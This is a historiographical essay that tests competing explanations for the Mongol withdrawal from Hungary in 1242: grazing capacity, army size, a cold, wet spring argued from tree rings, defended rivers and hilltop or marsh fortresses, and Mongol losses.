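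In the sixteenth century Hungary became one of Europe's two largest cattle exporters, occasionally sending more than 200,000 head abroad. Pinke and colleagues infer that millions of animals must have been grazing in the country to sustain this trade, and that the kingdom could have fed millions of horses in the thirteenth century. The inference about grazing animals is plausible, because cattle take years to grow and breeding stock has to stay behind. But it gives only weak support to the claim about horses, which concerns a different century and the whole kingdom, an area three times the size of the plain.

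### Can eighteenth-century cattle stand in for Mongol ponies?

The comparison is fairer than it looks. Pinke and colleagues report that historical ethnographers have found that herders in Debrecen and the Cuman settlements still worked much as their medieval predecessors had. The grey cattle of the early modern plain were also much heavier than steppe ponies and needed more forage, so counting one cow as one horse probably understates how many ponies the land could have fed.

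Much of the later grazing, however, was on *puszta*, the land of abandoned villages, and some of it must still have been under the plough in 1241. Laszlovszky (2018) doubts that the environment decided the Mongol withdrawal, but accepts that long-term climate change substantially altered Hungary's settlements and economy from as early as the mid-thirteenth century. Townspeople could also cut and store hay in summer, and Debrecen was presumably keeping as many animals as its land would take. Pow calculates that a similar density across the plain would give nearly 2.9 million animal units, but he rightly declines to treat this as a measure of medieval capacity. The records do rule out 120 acres per horse, and they make 25 look high for ordinary years.

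In the drought of 1862–63, according to the archaeologist István Fodor, rainfall on the plain fell by 40 to 43 per cent, the number of cattle and sheep by 80 per cent and the number of horses by 44 per cent. Pinke and colleagues took their count of animals in the six Cuman settlements from a book about this drought, and the count dates from just before it. The plain evidently could not keep a herd that size through a run of bad seasons.

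This matters for Batu because the Mongols reached Hungary at the end of a severe drought, according to the same article. Animal losses are only a rough guide to how much grass has failed, but they give some idea of the risk. If the plain had lost 44 per cent of its capacity, it could still have supported about 116,000 men with five horses each, even at Haw's higher figure of 10 acres per horse. If it had lost 80 per cent, a horse that normally needed 5 acres would have needed 25, and the plain would have supported only 83,000 men, which is Sinor's figure. Nobody knows whether the drought before 1242 was as bad as the one in the 1860s. Sinor's 25 acres per horse is probably too high as an average, but it could be correct for a bad enough year.

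### How many Mongols were there?

The size of the Mongol army is as uncertain as the amount of pasture. Sinor dismisses Roger of Torre Maggiore's figure of half a million men as an exaggeration and estimates 105,000 to 150,000. For the lower figure, he allows at least 10,000 men, one full Mongol division, for each of the four columns on the wings. He gives Batu's central force at least 65,000 because it defeated a Hungarian army estimated at roughly that size at Mohi. That inference is doubtful, because the Mongols surrounded the Hungarian camp in the dark and didn't have to outnumber the Hungarians to win.

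Other estimates are similar to the numbers given by Friar Julian, a Hungarian Dominican who was in north-eastern Russia shortly before the Mongols attacked it in the winter of 1237–38. He heard that they had 135,000 warriors of their own and 260,000 "slaves", meaning troops levied from conquered peoples. Hansgerd Göckenjan and James Ross Sweeney, who translated his report into German, took the total of about 400,000 as the number of troops in the entire empire. Göckenjan thought about a third of these, 130,000, went west with Batu. George Vernadsky had earlier suggested 120,000, and V. V. Kargalov between 120,000 and 140,000.

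These three estimates are for the western campaign as a whole. By the time Batu crossed the Carpathians, he had been fighting for five years, he had to hold a vast new territory behind him, and Güyük and Möngke had probably taken their troops home. He may well have had 100,000 men in Hungary, but 70,000 is just as plausible and would have fitted within the limit Sinor calculated in 1999.

### The end of winter

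Grass on the plain grows mainly from spring to autumn, and by the end of winter grazing animals are living on what remains from the year before. All these calculations spread the year's grass evenly over twelve months. A plain that could support a million horses on average might support far fewer in March, when Batu left.

Sinor cited only one medieval statement in direct support of his theory, and it concerns this time of year. Thomas of Split wrote that Qadan brought only part of his force to Split because it was the beginning of March and bitterly cold, and there was not enough grass for all the horses. Pow objects that Thomas was describing a seasonal shortage on a rugged strip of coast that has little in common with the Hungarian grassland. The difference in terrain is a good reason not to apply the remark to Batu's main army. The season is a weaker objection, since Batu was deciding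 to leave at about the time when, by Thomas's account, Qadan divided his force for lack of grass.

When the grass ran short in Dalmatia, Qadan sent some of his horses elsewhere, or left them behind, and carried on there with the rest until the end of the month. Batu had far more room to do the same. He could have spread his columns more thinly over the plain, or sent the weakest animals across the Carpathians to the open steppe that Cuman herders used in Wallachia, in what is now southern Romania. A shortage might therefore have split up the army for a few weeks without driving it out of Hungary.

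The main army had also prepared for winter. During 1241 the Mongols spared the crops, made the peasants bring in the harvest, and ordered servants to provide shelter and fodder for the horses. How much fodder they collected is unknown, but any they stored made the army less dependent on what its horses could dig out of the snow.

Sinor thought the Mongols withdrew to the steppe in 1242 for their horses' usual spring grazing and breeding, because Hungary was devastated and overgrazed. The need for a spring rest helps explain why they stopped fighting west of the Danube. But they had spent the previous spring and summer in Hungary, and their horses were still fit enough afterwards to cross the frozen Danube and chase the king to the Adriatic. Batu also left just as the new grass was about to grow, after the horses had already survived the winter.

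That makes sense only if the plain was in much worse condition than a year earlier. Twelve months of grazing may have left it that way, and whether the weather of early 1242 made things worse is disputed, but no known witness described such a decline. Pow finds almost no mention in the sources of a pasture shortage in Hungary, and they contain nothing like the Persian report of bare land on Hülegü's march. According to Pinke and colleagues, the Mongols also took so much livestock that Hungarian peasants had to harness themselves to their ploughs. Captured cattle and sheep were food and wealth, but they also ate grass, so an army whose horses were starving would have had good reason to slaughter most of the captured animals before it set out.

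### A campaign or a home

Sinor also meant his theory to explain why no nomadic people based in Hungary remained a great power for long. In his 1972 article he credited the pastures of Mongolia with more than 2.5 million animals, over twelve times his figure for the Hungarian plain. He argued that peoples north of China could therefore raise enough cavalry to conquer and rule parts of it, while the Huns and Avars in Europe could not match them, and the Magyars, the ancestors of the Hungarians, gradually took up the settled life of their neighbours. Bartosiewicz (2003) lends this some support in *A Millennium of Migrations*, a study of animal bones from the region's early settlements. He suggests that limited space and a milder climate pushed successive pastoral peoples on the plain to settle down.

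An army settling in Hungary for good would have needed more pasture than one spending a year there, because the soldiers' families and flocks would have had to come too. By Smith's figures, each household would then have needed grass for the equivalent of twenty-five horses. With 42,000 square kilometres of pasture, the plain could have supported fewer than 17,000 such households at Sinor's 25 acres per horse, or between 42,000 and 83,000 at Haw's 5 to 10 acres. So even on generous assumptions, Batu probably could not have settled an army of 100,000 there with all its animals.

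Part of the Mongol army might have been enough to hold Hungary. The Golden Horde later dominated the Russian principalities from the steppe, without moving its people into their forests. The Hungarian plain had also just taken in the Cumans, a nomadic people who fled there from the Mongols in 1239 with their families and some 40,000 warriors, if the figure that Sinor repeats is right. Cumans settled on the plain again after the invasion, often beside its larger rivers, though they were giving up the nomadic life.

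King Béla IV of Hungary wrote to Pope Innocent IV, probably in 1247 or 1248, that the Mongols could settle their families and animals in his country "marvelously well", and better than elsewhere. He reminded the pope that Attila, whom he called Totila, had come from the east and used Hungary as a base for subduing the west. Pow regards the letter as especially damaging to environmental explanations because Béla wrote it after the occupation and knew how it had gone.

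But Béla was seeking help by warning that all Europe was in danger, so he had every reason to describe his kingdom as the perfect camp for an invader. He was also describing what the Mongols might do in future, with their families, and not how their horses had fared in March 1242. His letter is therefore better evidence against Sinor's view of Hungary as a poor base than against a temporary shortage at the end of one winter. Even on Hungary's value as a base, it is the opinion of a well-informed but interested party.

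### Did the Mongols care?

David Morgan, the author of a standard history of the Mongols, doubted the details of Sinor's calculation but still thought that the theory "provides a much more satisfactory explanation" than the khan's death for why the withdrawal was both sudden and permanent. A shortage of grass might explain the suddenness, but it explains the permanence only if the Mongols decided that Hungary was not worth having. They did not behave as if they had, since they later made threats and raids and went on to rule parts of south-eastern Europe.

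Joseph Fletcher, who preferred the political explanation, did not believe that the Mongols planned their conquests by calculating how many animals the land could feed. He pointed out that a lack of grazing or fodder had not stopped them from riding through the rice fields of southern China and Vietnam, fighting on elephants in Burma, or sending fleets to Japan and Indonesia. Charles Halperin likewise thought that victories drove further conquests, whether or not the land suited herders.

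Fletcher's examples show that the Mongols were willing to begin a campaign where there was little grass. They are less useful for deciding whether an army could stay there, because the invasions of Japan, Vietnam and Indonesia all failed, for whatever reason. Most of these campaigns also came later, when Qubilai could draw on China's grain, infantry and ships. Batu had nothing comparable in 1242. Still, Fletcher's point counts heavily against any theory that Mongol commanders surveyed the plain, found it too small and withdrew.

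Grass was probably scarce in the late winter of 1242, at least in Dalmatia, and the shortage may have made Batu more willing to leave. The evidence that it forced him out is weak, because it consists of one remark about the coast and a calculation whose result depends on the acreage chosen. Later armies of the Golden Horde could leave behind horses that were unable to keep up. When Töle Buqa invaded Poland in 1287, he left his ailing horses to graze near Volodymyr, in what is now western Ukraine.

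## Did a cold, wet 1242 drive the Mongols out?

Denis Sinor treated the carrying capacity of the Hungarian plain as more or less fixed, which leaves the timing of the withdrawal unexplained. If the plain was too small for Batu's army in March 1242, it had been too small in May 1241 as well. A sudden change in the weather would fit the dates better. In *Climatic and environmental aspects of the Mongol withdrawal from Hungary in 1242* (2016), Ulf Büntgen, who reconstructs past climates from tree rings, and Nicola Di Cosmo, a historian of East Asia, argued that Hungary had suited the Mongols in 1241, but that a cold, wet spell early in 1242 turned much of the plain into marsh.

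They write in their summary that the weather "arguably contributed" to the Mongols' decision, but in their discussion they make a stronger claim, describing the changed conditions as "forcing them to withdraw". WSL, Büntgen's research institute, used the stronger version in the title of its announcement, *How climate forced the Mongols to leave Hungary in 1242*, though it also warned there against explanations with a single cause. Few historians would object to the weaker version, but the stronger one depends on every step between the frost and the retreat being correct.

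### From frost to retreat

After several warm summers, the Mongols found firm ground and enough fodder when they rode into Hungary in the spring of 1241. The following winter was severe, with heavy snow and ice thick enough to carry an army over the Danube. Then came the thaw. Most low-lying soils in Hungary drain poorly, and the land can quickly become marsh when snowmelt and rain coincide at the end of winter. The risk was greater in the thirteenth century than it is today, because large-scale drainage began only some five hundred years later.

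According to Büntgen and Di Cosmo, the wet soil delayed spring growth and left less grass. The horses were already weak from the winter and could go only where grass remained. Commanders therefore struggled to gather enough men for their usual tactics or to work their siege engines, and fortified towns held out. The soldiers were also running short of food, partly because the Mongols had killed or driven away so many of the people who grew it. The Mongol leaders then gave up an occupation that their army could no longer sustain.

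Büntgen and Di Cosmo use the same argument to explain the route home. They suggest that the main army left through Serbia and Bulgaria, possibly to reach higher and drier ground along the Carpathian foothills. They compare this with a letter of 1260 in which Hülegü told the king of France that he had moved troops from Syria to the mountains. But Hülegü was writing about summer heat and grass that his army had already eaten, not mud. And if Pow is right that most of the army went back through the Carpathians, as Roger of Torre Maggiore's account of the march implies, the main army made no southern detour that needs explaining.

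Some of the written evidence for the weather is thin. Roger mentioned the heat in the Hungarian camp during the battle of Mohi, and Büntgen and Di Cosmo take this as a sign of a warm spring. Kiss (2000), in *Weather Events During the First Tartar Invasion in Hungary (1241-42)*, had already pointed out that the heat could have come from men crowded into a small space. ("Tartar" was the usual European name for the Mongols.) She also noted that the swamps along the river Sajó were impassable at the time. So at least one Hungarian river had deep mud beside it in April 1241, after three warm summers, and it helped the Mongols. Pinke and colleagues quote a report that almost all of the fleeing Hungarian army drowned in a swamp near the battlefield.

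Büntgen and Di Cosmo also suggest that winter came early in 1241, citing the Mongols' orders that servants prepare shelter and fodder for the horses. But any army planning to winter in Hungary would have given the same orders, whatever the weather.

### Summer tree rings and a spring retreat

The tree rings are much better evidence, though for a different season. Büntgen and Di Cosmo compared five records of summer temperature, from places as far apart as Scandinavia and the Altai mountains of southern Siberia. Only two, from the Romanian Carpathians and the Austrian Alps, match summer temperatures in Hungary closely enough to be useful. Both show above-average temperatures in the summers from 1238 to 1241 and a sharp cooling in 1242. A separate reconstruction for all of Europe shows the same change, with cool summers until 1244.

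The evidence for moisture comes from yearly maps based on tree rings from across Europe. The maps divide the continent into half-degree squares and rate the soil in each from −6 (very dry) to +6 (very wet). In 1241 most of Europe between Spain and the Baltic was unusually dry. In 1242 southern Poland, most of what is now the Czech Republic, western Slovakia, eastern Austria and north-western Hungary were exceptionally wet.

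In *Contextualizing the Mongol Invasion of Hungary in 1241–42*, Laszlovszky, Pow and colleagues (2018) do not dispute the climatic trend, only the idea that it was the main cause of the withdrawal. However, the temperature and moisture reconstructions both describe June to August, and the Mongols began to leave in March. A cool July is poor evidence of what February was like. The moisture scores are a little more helpful because soil stays damp for months, so a high summer score may partly reflect a wet spring, though it may equally reflect heavy rain in July. Büntgen did not distinguish between the seasons when he told Earth Magazine, in *Bad weather hampered Mongol invasion of Europe*, that it had turned much colder and wetter between 1241 and 1242.

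We know the weather during the campaign itself only from written accounts. Kiss collected 41 reports, 24 of them about hunger, but only seven of her sources describe the weather directly. Two letters to the pope give the best dates. On 19 January 1242 King Béla wrote that the Mongols had not yet crossed the Danube, and on 2 February other Hungarians reported that they had. The table lists the written reports and the tree-ring evidence in order.

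| Date | Weather | Evidence | Mongol army |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summers of 1238–41 | Warm, and dry in 1241 | Tree rings | Conquers the Russian principalities and eastern Hungary |
| January 1242 | Hard frost, deep snow, Danube frozen | Roger, Thomas of Split, letters | Crosses the Danube between 19 January and 2 February |
| Soon after 2 February | Thaw at Székesfehérvár | Roger | Fails to take the fortified town |
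| Early March | Hard frost on the way to Split | Thomas of Split | Qadan goes on with part of his force |
| Rest of March | No direct report from the plain | None | Withdraws |
| June–August 1242 | Cool, and very wet in the north-west | Tree rings | Already gone |
| October 1242 | Frost in Austria | Austrian chronicle | Already gone |

The reports describe a freeze, a thaw and another freeze. Kiss lists no heavy rain or flood on the Great Hungarian Plain in early 1242. Thomas of Split, the only writer to mention a lack of grass, blamed it on the cold. Kiss thinks the March frost may have reached Slavonia and south-western Hungary as well as the coast. If so, it would have held back the new grass, and this is the best support for a link between the weather and the horses' food. But frost also hardens mud, so the colder March was, the less likely it is that marsh slowed the army.

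It is also unclear how unusual the winter was. Roger wrote that the Danube had not frozen like this for many years, but in the nineteenth century solid ice covered the river at Budapest in 68 per cent of winters. Kiss concludes that the winter of 1241–42, or at least part of it, was colder than usual, but that nobody can tell from these sources how severe it was or how long the ice lasted.

The location of the wet area is an even bigger problem for the hypothesis, which requires marsh across the Great Hungarian Plain, where the Mongols had kept their horses for most of a year. Most of the plain lies east of the Danube, but Büntgen and Di Cosmo's own maps show Hungary's exceptional wetness in 1242 only in the north-west. They report that the wet conditions there lasted until 1246, while the lands to the south and east were dry.

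The Mongols could still have met flooding. Part of their army was west of the Danube in February and March, and some of that country lay within the wet area. Rivers can also carry a flood a long way, so meltwater from Austria and Slovakia could have covered land along the Danube even if little rain fell there. But a flood large enough to drive out the Mongols should have left some trace in the chronicles. Far fewer sources survive for the Mongol invasion of Hungary in 1285, yet they repeatedly mention bad weather and famine. Carts would also have been the first things to get stuck in a marsh, but Roger remembered the army of 1242 going home with great carts of plunder.

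### Székesfehérvár and Trogir

Two places let us test the claim that wet ground ruined Mongol attacks, because a thirteenth-century writer blamed the ground for the failure there. One is Székesfehérvár, the coronation town of the Hungarian kings, about sixty kilometres south-west of Buda. The fortified town stood on an island in a swamp, and foreign townspeople lived in a settlement on firm land at the edge. The Mongols probably arrived soon after 2 February. They easily took and destroyed the settlement but never captured the island. Roger wrote that they could not take it because the snow and ice were about to melt.

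Thomas of Split did not mention a thaw, but he wrote that the swamp played an important part in the town's defence. Kiss points out that a swamp protects a town only if it has not frozen hard, so Thomas's account indirectly supports Roger's. The thaw probably happened and probably helped save the town, though Kiss treats it as one reason among several.

Pinke and colleagues object that marsh at Székesfehérvár was not unusual. Builders on the Hungarian lowlands chose islands in the marshes to keep attackers out, and a print of 1667 still shows the town surrounded by marsh. The Mongols also failed at Breslau, now Wrocław in Poland, which had similar natural defences. In *Reply to 'Climate of doubt'*, Büntgen and Di Cosmo (2017) say that a seventeenth-century picture cannot show the conditions of spring 1242. They add that if the marshes were there to hinder an enemy, they must have hindered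 the Mongols.

Both sides are right about the marsh, but the siege of Székesfehérvár is no evidence that conditions in 1242 were exceptionally bad. If water normally protected the town, the unusual thing about that winter was the frost, which briefly gave the Mongols a chance to ride up to the walls. The thaw then returned the town to its ordinary state. In a milder winter, the Mongols would have had no ice to cross. Wet ground did defeat them there, but it would have done so in almost any year.

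The other place is Trogir, on the Dalmatian coast, where Qadan arrived in pursuit of the king. Thomas is a good witness for this part of the campaign. He was archdeacon of nearby Split (Spalato in Italian), and Sweeney, in *Thomas of Spalato and the Mongols*, says he saw Qadan's horsemen appear before that city. According to Thomas, the Mongols had to withdraw from Trogir because deep mud in the water between the town and the mainland kept them from reaching the walls.

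Büntgen and Di Cosmo cite Trogir as evidence that the Mongols struggled in flooded, muddy terrain. But Trogir is an island in the Adriatic, separated from the mainland by a channel of seawater, as Pinke and colleagues point out. Melting snow in Hungary could not have filled the channel, which would have been just as muddy in 1241. Büntgen and Di Cosmo do not mention Trogir in their reply, so the objection remains unanswered.

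The Mongols also failed to take the citadel of Esztergom and the monastery of Pannonhalma, both west of the Danube. The sources attribute those failures to the defenders and do not mention the weather.

### Flooding and grass

Büntgen and Di Cosmo assume that wet soil reduces grassland yields. Pinke and colleagues reply that on the Hungarian plain, where drought is the usual danger, spring floods have generally been good for grazing. In the temperate zone, a flood at first increases grass growth. If the water stays, the land still produces plenty of fodder, though water plants gradually replace some of the better grasses.

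They also examined modern harvests. From 1921 to 2010, year-to-year increases in rainfall between March and August went with higher yields of four important Hungarian crops. They admit that no rainfall measurements exist for 1241–42, and offer the modern figures only as an analogy.

Büntgen and Di Cosmo call these figures anachronistic, and they have a good case for crops. Hungarians have drained a great deal of marsh for ploughland since the eighteenth century, so rain that helped a drained field in 1950 might have flooded the same field in 1242. Water levels had also been rising since the twelfth century, and people were moving their villages to higher ground. But Büntgen and Di Cosmo's reply is mostly about farmland, and they offer no evidence that floods reduced the growth of the natural pasture that the Mongols' horses ate.

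Neither side has shown how much grass there was in March. A flood can help a meadow grow over a whole season and still leave horses with nothing to eat while the meadow is under water. If Pinke and colleagues are right, Batu could have expected good grazing by early summer. That would make the timing of his departure strange if grass was his main concern, but his horses still had to survive the weeks before summer.

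Büntgen and Di Cosmo also accuse their critics of confusing the wealth of the land with an army's ability to fight on it. The distinction is fair, since good pasture can be too soft for cavalry, but there is little sign that mud was slowing the Mongols. Qadan's men crossed the frozen Danube in late January or early February, rode through Slavonia and Croatia, and were approaching Split in early March. Mud does not seem to have held them up, although their route soon took them away from the plain.

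Pinke and colleagues also object that after leaving Hungary, Batu made his base near the Volga delta, which is marshy too, and that the plains of Hungary and Poland grow more grass than the land around the delta. They conclude that marsh cannot have been decisive. Büntgen and Di Cosmo do not respond to this in their reply, but they could have pointed out that herding on the lower Volga was very different from besieging a town during a thaw, because herders could use the wet meadows at their best and move to dry steppe when the meadows flooded.

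The Mongols' choice to live beside the Volga delta is a stronger argument against the 2016 article's broader suggestion that they never seriously tried to conquer Hungary again because they had learned how easily its plains flooded. People who chose to live there are unlikely to have rejected a whole country for being wet. Büntgen and Di Cosmo have a better answer to the objection based on King Béla's warning to the pope that the Mongols could easily settle in Hungary. They say the warning has no bearing on the state of the country in spring 1242.

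Büntgen and Di Cosmo also have the stronger argument about the archaeology. Excavators have found most of the burnt villages and buried coins from the invasion on the Great Hungarian Plain and just west of the Danube. Pinke and colleagues take this to mean that mud did not impede the Mongols there. Büntgen and Di Cosmo answer that the damage dates from 1241, when the Mongol campaign was succeeding. The coins cannot be dated closely enough to show whether a village burned in August 1241 or in March 1242, so Pinke and colleagues' objection fails.

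Western Hungary came through largely unharmed, and there are simpler reasons for this than the one Büntgen and Di Cosmo suggest, which is that the Mongols attacked it in worse weather. The Mongols held the east for about nine months before they crossed the Danube, but spent only about two months in the west. Laszlovszky and colleagues add that dense woods in the south-west gave people somewhere to hide.

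### The famine of 1242–43

After the invasion, Hungary suffered a famine that some chroniclers thought killed more people than the Mongols had. Several described packs of wolves attacking people, even in their houses. Büntgen and Di Cosmo suggest that the cold, wet weather helped ruin the harvest of 1242, and they count a food shortage among the reasons the Mongols withdrew.

Contemporaries had a simpler explanation. Thomas of Split wrote that farmers could not bring in one harvest or plant the next because of the Mongols. Kiss estimates that people east of the Danube missed at least two sowings and one harvest, and says the Mongols also took or destroyed the stored seed. Simon of Saint-Quentin, a Dominican whom the pope sent to the Mongols a few years later, reported that famine followed in every country the Mongols destroyed. Laszlovszky and colleagues think the Mongols caused famines deliberately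 to break resistance.

The weather may still have made the hunger worse. Kiss, who blames the Mongols for most of it, suggests that the long winter frosts could have damaged crops and killed surviving livestock, and that the October frost in Austria may have reached Hungary too. Locusts also appeared in great numbers during the famine or soon after it. In their reply, Büntgen and Di Cosmo cite research that attributes a Hungarian famine of 1315–17 to cold and flooding. This is reasonable evidence that wet weather could cause hunger in Hungary, but it does not show that wet weather was a major cause in 1242, when the invasion was already a sufficient one.

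Whoever is right, the famine came too late to have caused the withdrawal. The crops that failed in 1242 would have ripened in the summer, months after the Mongols had left. Büntgen and Di Cosmo argue that the Mongols saw the famine coming, because they stopped giving their prisoners proper food and fed them scraps. But Roger, who was one of the prisoners, placed this change on the march out of the country, after Batu had decided to leave. Roger had also heard that the Mongols intended to kill the prisoners anyway.

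A famine among farmers also wouldn't necessarily have left the Mongols hungry. They lived mainly on their animals, and they had just taken most of Hungary's livestock as well. They would have gone hungry only if the herds were starving too, which again depends on how much grass there was in March.

### Drought and the advance of the 1230s

Wet ground may have slowed Mongol cavalry, and Yue and colleagues argue that dry ground helped it during Batu's conquest of the Russian principalities. They combined rings from living trees in European Russia with rings from old buildings and archaeological timber to build a continuous series from 943 to 2019. They used this series to estimate how moist the soil was each summer across the East European Plain, the lowland that covers most of European Russia. The estimates accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in the modern data used to check them.

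Even with that much uncertainty, the nine dry summers from 1230 to 1238 stand out. Yue and colleagues calculate that a drought this long and severe should occur on the plain only about once in 250 years. It could well have weakened the principalities, because stores can make up for one bad harvest but not for a long series of them.

Their other proposal, that drought made the grassland firmer and easier for horsemen to cross, has the same problem with seasons as the Hungarian hypothesis. Batu's army reached the Russian city of Ryazan in December 1237 and took Kiev in December 1240. In a Russian winter, frost would have hardened the ground whether the summer had been wet or dry. The drought had also been over for two years when Kiev fell. For the claim about hard ground, Yue and colleagues cite the 2016 article by Büntgen and Di Cosmo and a study of grassland plants. Büntgen also co-wrote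 the new article, so it is not independent support for the 2016 one.

Yue and colleagues add very little about Hungary. They remark that rain was plentiful during both the rise of the Mongol Empire in 1211 and its retreat from Europe in 1242, while its wars of expansion took place during droughts. But their new tree rings come from European Russia, and they rely on earlier work for central Europe. The match between wet years and retreat is also weak evidence because it is based on only one retreat.

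Their results on vegetation are more useful, and they count against the idea that a short spell of poor grazing could have driven Batu out. On the East European Plain, tree rings tend to be wider in years when satellites measure more summer plant growth (a correlation of 0.53). The drought of the 1230s therefore probably meant thinner grass as well as poorer harvests. Batu's army began its western campaign during that drought and kept enough horses alive to go on to Hungary. It had more room in Russia than in Hungary, but it had clearly learned to manage on poor pasture.

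Wet ground did limit the Mongols in Hungary, and it probably saved the town of Székesfehérvár. But the evidence that it forced them to leave the country is weak, because the tree rings describe the wrong season and mostly the wrong area, and no witness reported an army unable to move. The Mongols could also wait for water to freeze before crossing it. Laszlovszky and colleagues note that, according to Friar Julian, they had deliberately done this before attacking the Russian principalities. Batu crossed the Danube in the same way, and if a thaw had been his only problem in March 1242, he could have rested his horses on drier land and tried again the next winter.

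## Rivers, fortresses and losses in Hungary

Batu had to wait for the Danube to freeze because Hungarians were defending the far bank. His riders had reached Pest by 15 April 1241, about five weeks after the main column came through the Carpathians, but the army did not cross the river for more than nine months. Historians who attribute the withdrawal to military resistance emphasize this delay. They argue that the defended river, and then the strongholds behind it, took so much of the Mongols' time and strength that Batu gave up a conquest he had meant to complete.

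### Nine months at the Danube

The Mongols destroyed most of the army that fought at Mohi, but some of Hungary's soldiers had not been there. Laszlovszky and colleagues note that Count Ladislaus of Somogy was still on his way with his men when he heard of the defeat. Bishop Benedict of Oradea had escaped across the Danube with his troops before the battle. On 19 January 1242 King Béla wrote to the pope that a huge number of Hungarians had so far kept the Mongols from crossing. He asked for volunteers, particularly Venetian crossbowmen, to join this "wall" of men. Pow concludes that crossbows, and probably artillery, had held the river. The request could also mean that the defenders were short of both.

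Water alone would not have stopped the Mongols. Steppe peoples crossed rivers on inflated skins or bags of straw, and Hungarian and Polish writers had described the practice decades before the invasion. *The Mongol Invasion of Hungary in 1241–1242* (Sebők, 2024) describes how one wing of Batu's army forded the Sajó at Mohi and another crossed on makeshift rafts. But the Hungarians were defending the bridge, and a Mongol general died there with some of the best-armoured troops. Batu and Sübe'etei later quarrelled over the losses. The Danube is many times wider than the Sajó, and men floating across it would have been easy targets.

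No medieval writer explained the long wait. Sebők suggests that the army was tired after years of fighting without a proper rest, and that Batu may have heard of a crusade gathering in Germany. Duke Frederick II of Austria had also driven off the Mongols who attacked his borders, so they could not surround western Hungary. Yurasov considers the halt a strategic mistake because it gave the Hungarians time to repair their walls and look for allies. But Batu still had plenty to do in the east. His men had to besiege at least five strongholds between Oradea and Cenad alone, on the eastern side of the plain, including an abbey and a river island. The halt may therefore have been partly a choice at first.

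By winter the Mongols clearly wanted to cross the river. Roger of Torre Maggiore wrote that the Hungarians broke the ice every day and fought on it. The Mongols left cattle and horses on the bank for three days, apparently unguarded, to find out whether the ice would bear cavalry. When the Hungarians crossed and drove the animals back to their own side, the Mongols knew the ice was thick enough and followed. They probably would not have needed this trick if they had thought they could force a crossing another way.

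### The letter of 2 February 1242

Soon after the crossing, Hungarian churchmen, nobles and townspeople appealed to the papacy for help. They wrote that they had withdrawn, well armed and in large numbers, into fortified places, and they named seventeen. Twelve were west or south of the Danube: Székesfehérvár, Esztergom, Veszprém, Tihany, Győr, Németújvár, Pannonhalma, Moson, Sopron, Kőszeg, Zalavár and Léka. The other five, in the north, were Pozsony (now Bratislava), Nitra, Komárom, Fülek and Abaújvár. They were confident they could hold out, and said they feared Mongol tricks more than attacks.

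The letter is good evidence of how many places were still in Hungarian hands when the western campaign began, but not of how many later beat off an attack. According to Yurasov, Béla had been forced to hand over three western counties, apparently Moson, Sopron and Pozsony, to Frederick of Austria, and Austrian control saved them from the Mongols. The strongholds that gave those counties their names are all on the list. Roger, describing the end of the campaign, named only three places in the region that the Mongols had not conquered: Székesfehérvár, Pannonhalma and the citadel of Esztergom. Since the Mongols spent only about two months west of the Danube and kept mostly to the main roads, many of the other places probably never faced a serious siege.

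Esztergom was the wealthiest town in the kingdom. Batu's men set up thirty siege engines and took the town, but the inhabitants had already destroyed their dyed cloth, killed their horses and buried their gold and silver. Roger wrote that Batu was so angry he ordered 300 women killed. Batu never took the hilltop citadel, which a Count Simon held with Spanish crossbowmen.

The monastery of Pannonhalma, also on a hilltop, survived after its defenders hurriedly strengthened its dilapidated walls during 1241, though its abbot's letters suggest that it suffered enormous damage. It is weaker evidence than Esztergom of how well walls protected against the Mongols, because Roger wrote that the besiegers were suddenly called back. They might have taken the monastery if they had stayed.

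The table compares these places with others that the Mongols attacked or approached.

| Place | Site | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pest | Level ground beside the Danube | Fell quickly |
| Pereg, a refuge for peasants from seventy villages | Open plain, with a moat | Fell after a week |
| Citadel of Esztergom | Hilltop | Held out |
| Pannonhalma | Hilltop | Held out until the besiegers left |
| Székesfehérvár | Island in a marsh | Held out |
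| Klis, in Dalmatia | Rugged height | Held out until the Mongols learned that the king was elsewhere |
| Trogir, in Dalmatia | Island in the Adriatic | Qadan could not reach the walls |

### Why hills and marshes cost time

The Hungarian medievalist Erik Fügedi, whose work Pow draws on, found that the places in the February letter were often on heights or had stone walls, which were then rare in Hungary. The kings had discouraged strong fortifications because they feared rebellion. Muslims from Hungary told the geographer Yaqut in the 1220s that their king would not let them wall their towns. Most of the older county strongholds were built of earth and timber, and many stood on level ground.

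The Mongols had an effective method against such places. Archers kept the defenders under heavy fire while catapults and incendiaries damaged the ramparts, and prisoners filled in the moat so that the attackers could rush across. But filling in a moat was no help against a fortress on a hill, and marshes kept both siege engines and men at a distance. The Mongols also had to fight sieges on foot, where their speed and horsemanship were of little use. Het'um, an Armenian prince and historian who had campaigned with them, thought them brave mounted archers but slow and not very good as infantry. Their commanders often led assaults in person, so a failed assault could kill senior men. At Kozelsk, a Russian town that held out for two months in 1238, a chronicler counted 4,000 Mongol dead, including the sons of three generals.

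An army could march past a fortress only if it left men to watch it. Carpini reported that the Mongols would detach 3,000 or 4,000 men, or more, to continue a siege while the rest moved on. At 3,000 men each, the seventeen places in the February letter would have required 51,000, about half the army by Sinor's estimate. Batu didn't have to surround all of them at once, but he couldn't safely ignore them. The besiegers also had to graze their horses in the same area for weeks, and in February there was little fresh grass.

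*Deep ditches and well-built walls* (Pow, 2012) argues that the Mongols could not overcome European fortifications in the 1240s with the men and siege engines they had. Hungary is poor evidence for so strong a claim, because Batu's army left after a short winter campaign in the west and never tried a long siege of the best strongholds. But the failures at Esztergom and elsewhere do show that taking western Hungary would have been much slower than defeating the Hungarian army had been.

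### How heavy were the Mongol losses?

Writers on both sides described hard fighting in Hungary, and no other explanation of the withdrawal has support from both sides. Carpini heard that many Mongols had died in Poland and Hungary, and that Batu had drawn his sword to stop his men from fleeing. In Mongolia he strayed into a cemetery for men killed in Hungary, where angry guards confronted him. The official history of the Yuan dynasty includes a biography of Sübe'etei based on a lost Mongolian text. According to the biography, the princes wanted to retreat after the losses at the bridge at Mohi, but Sübe'etei shamed them into fighting on by declaring that he would not turn back before he reached the Danube.

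This is good evidence that the Mongols found Mohi frightening, but not that it crippled them. According to the biography, the general died with dozens of armoured men, and Sebők gives the number as thirty. Pow points out that the cemetery probably held mainly nobles, because few other families could have had a body brought so far. An army of 70,000 or more could lose a few hundred nobles and still fight. The Mongols won the battle, occupied half the kingdom and stayed another eleven months, so the princes' alarm at the bridge can't by itself explain why the army left.

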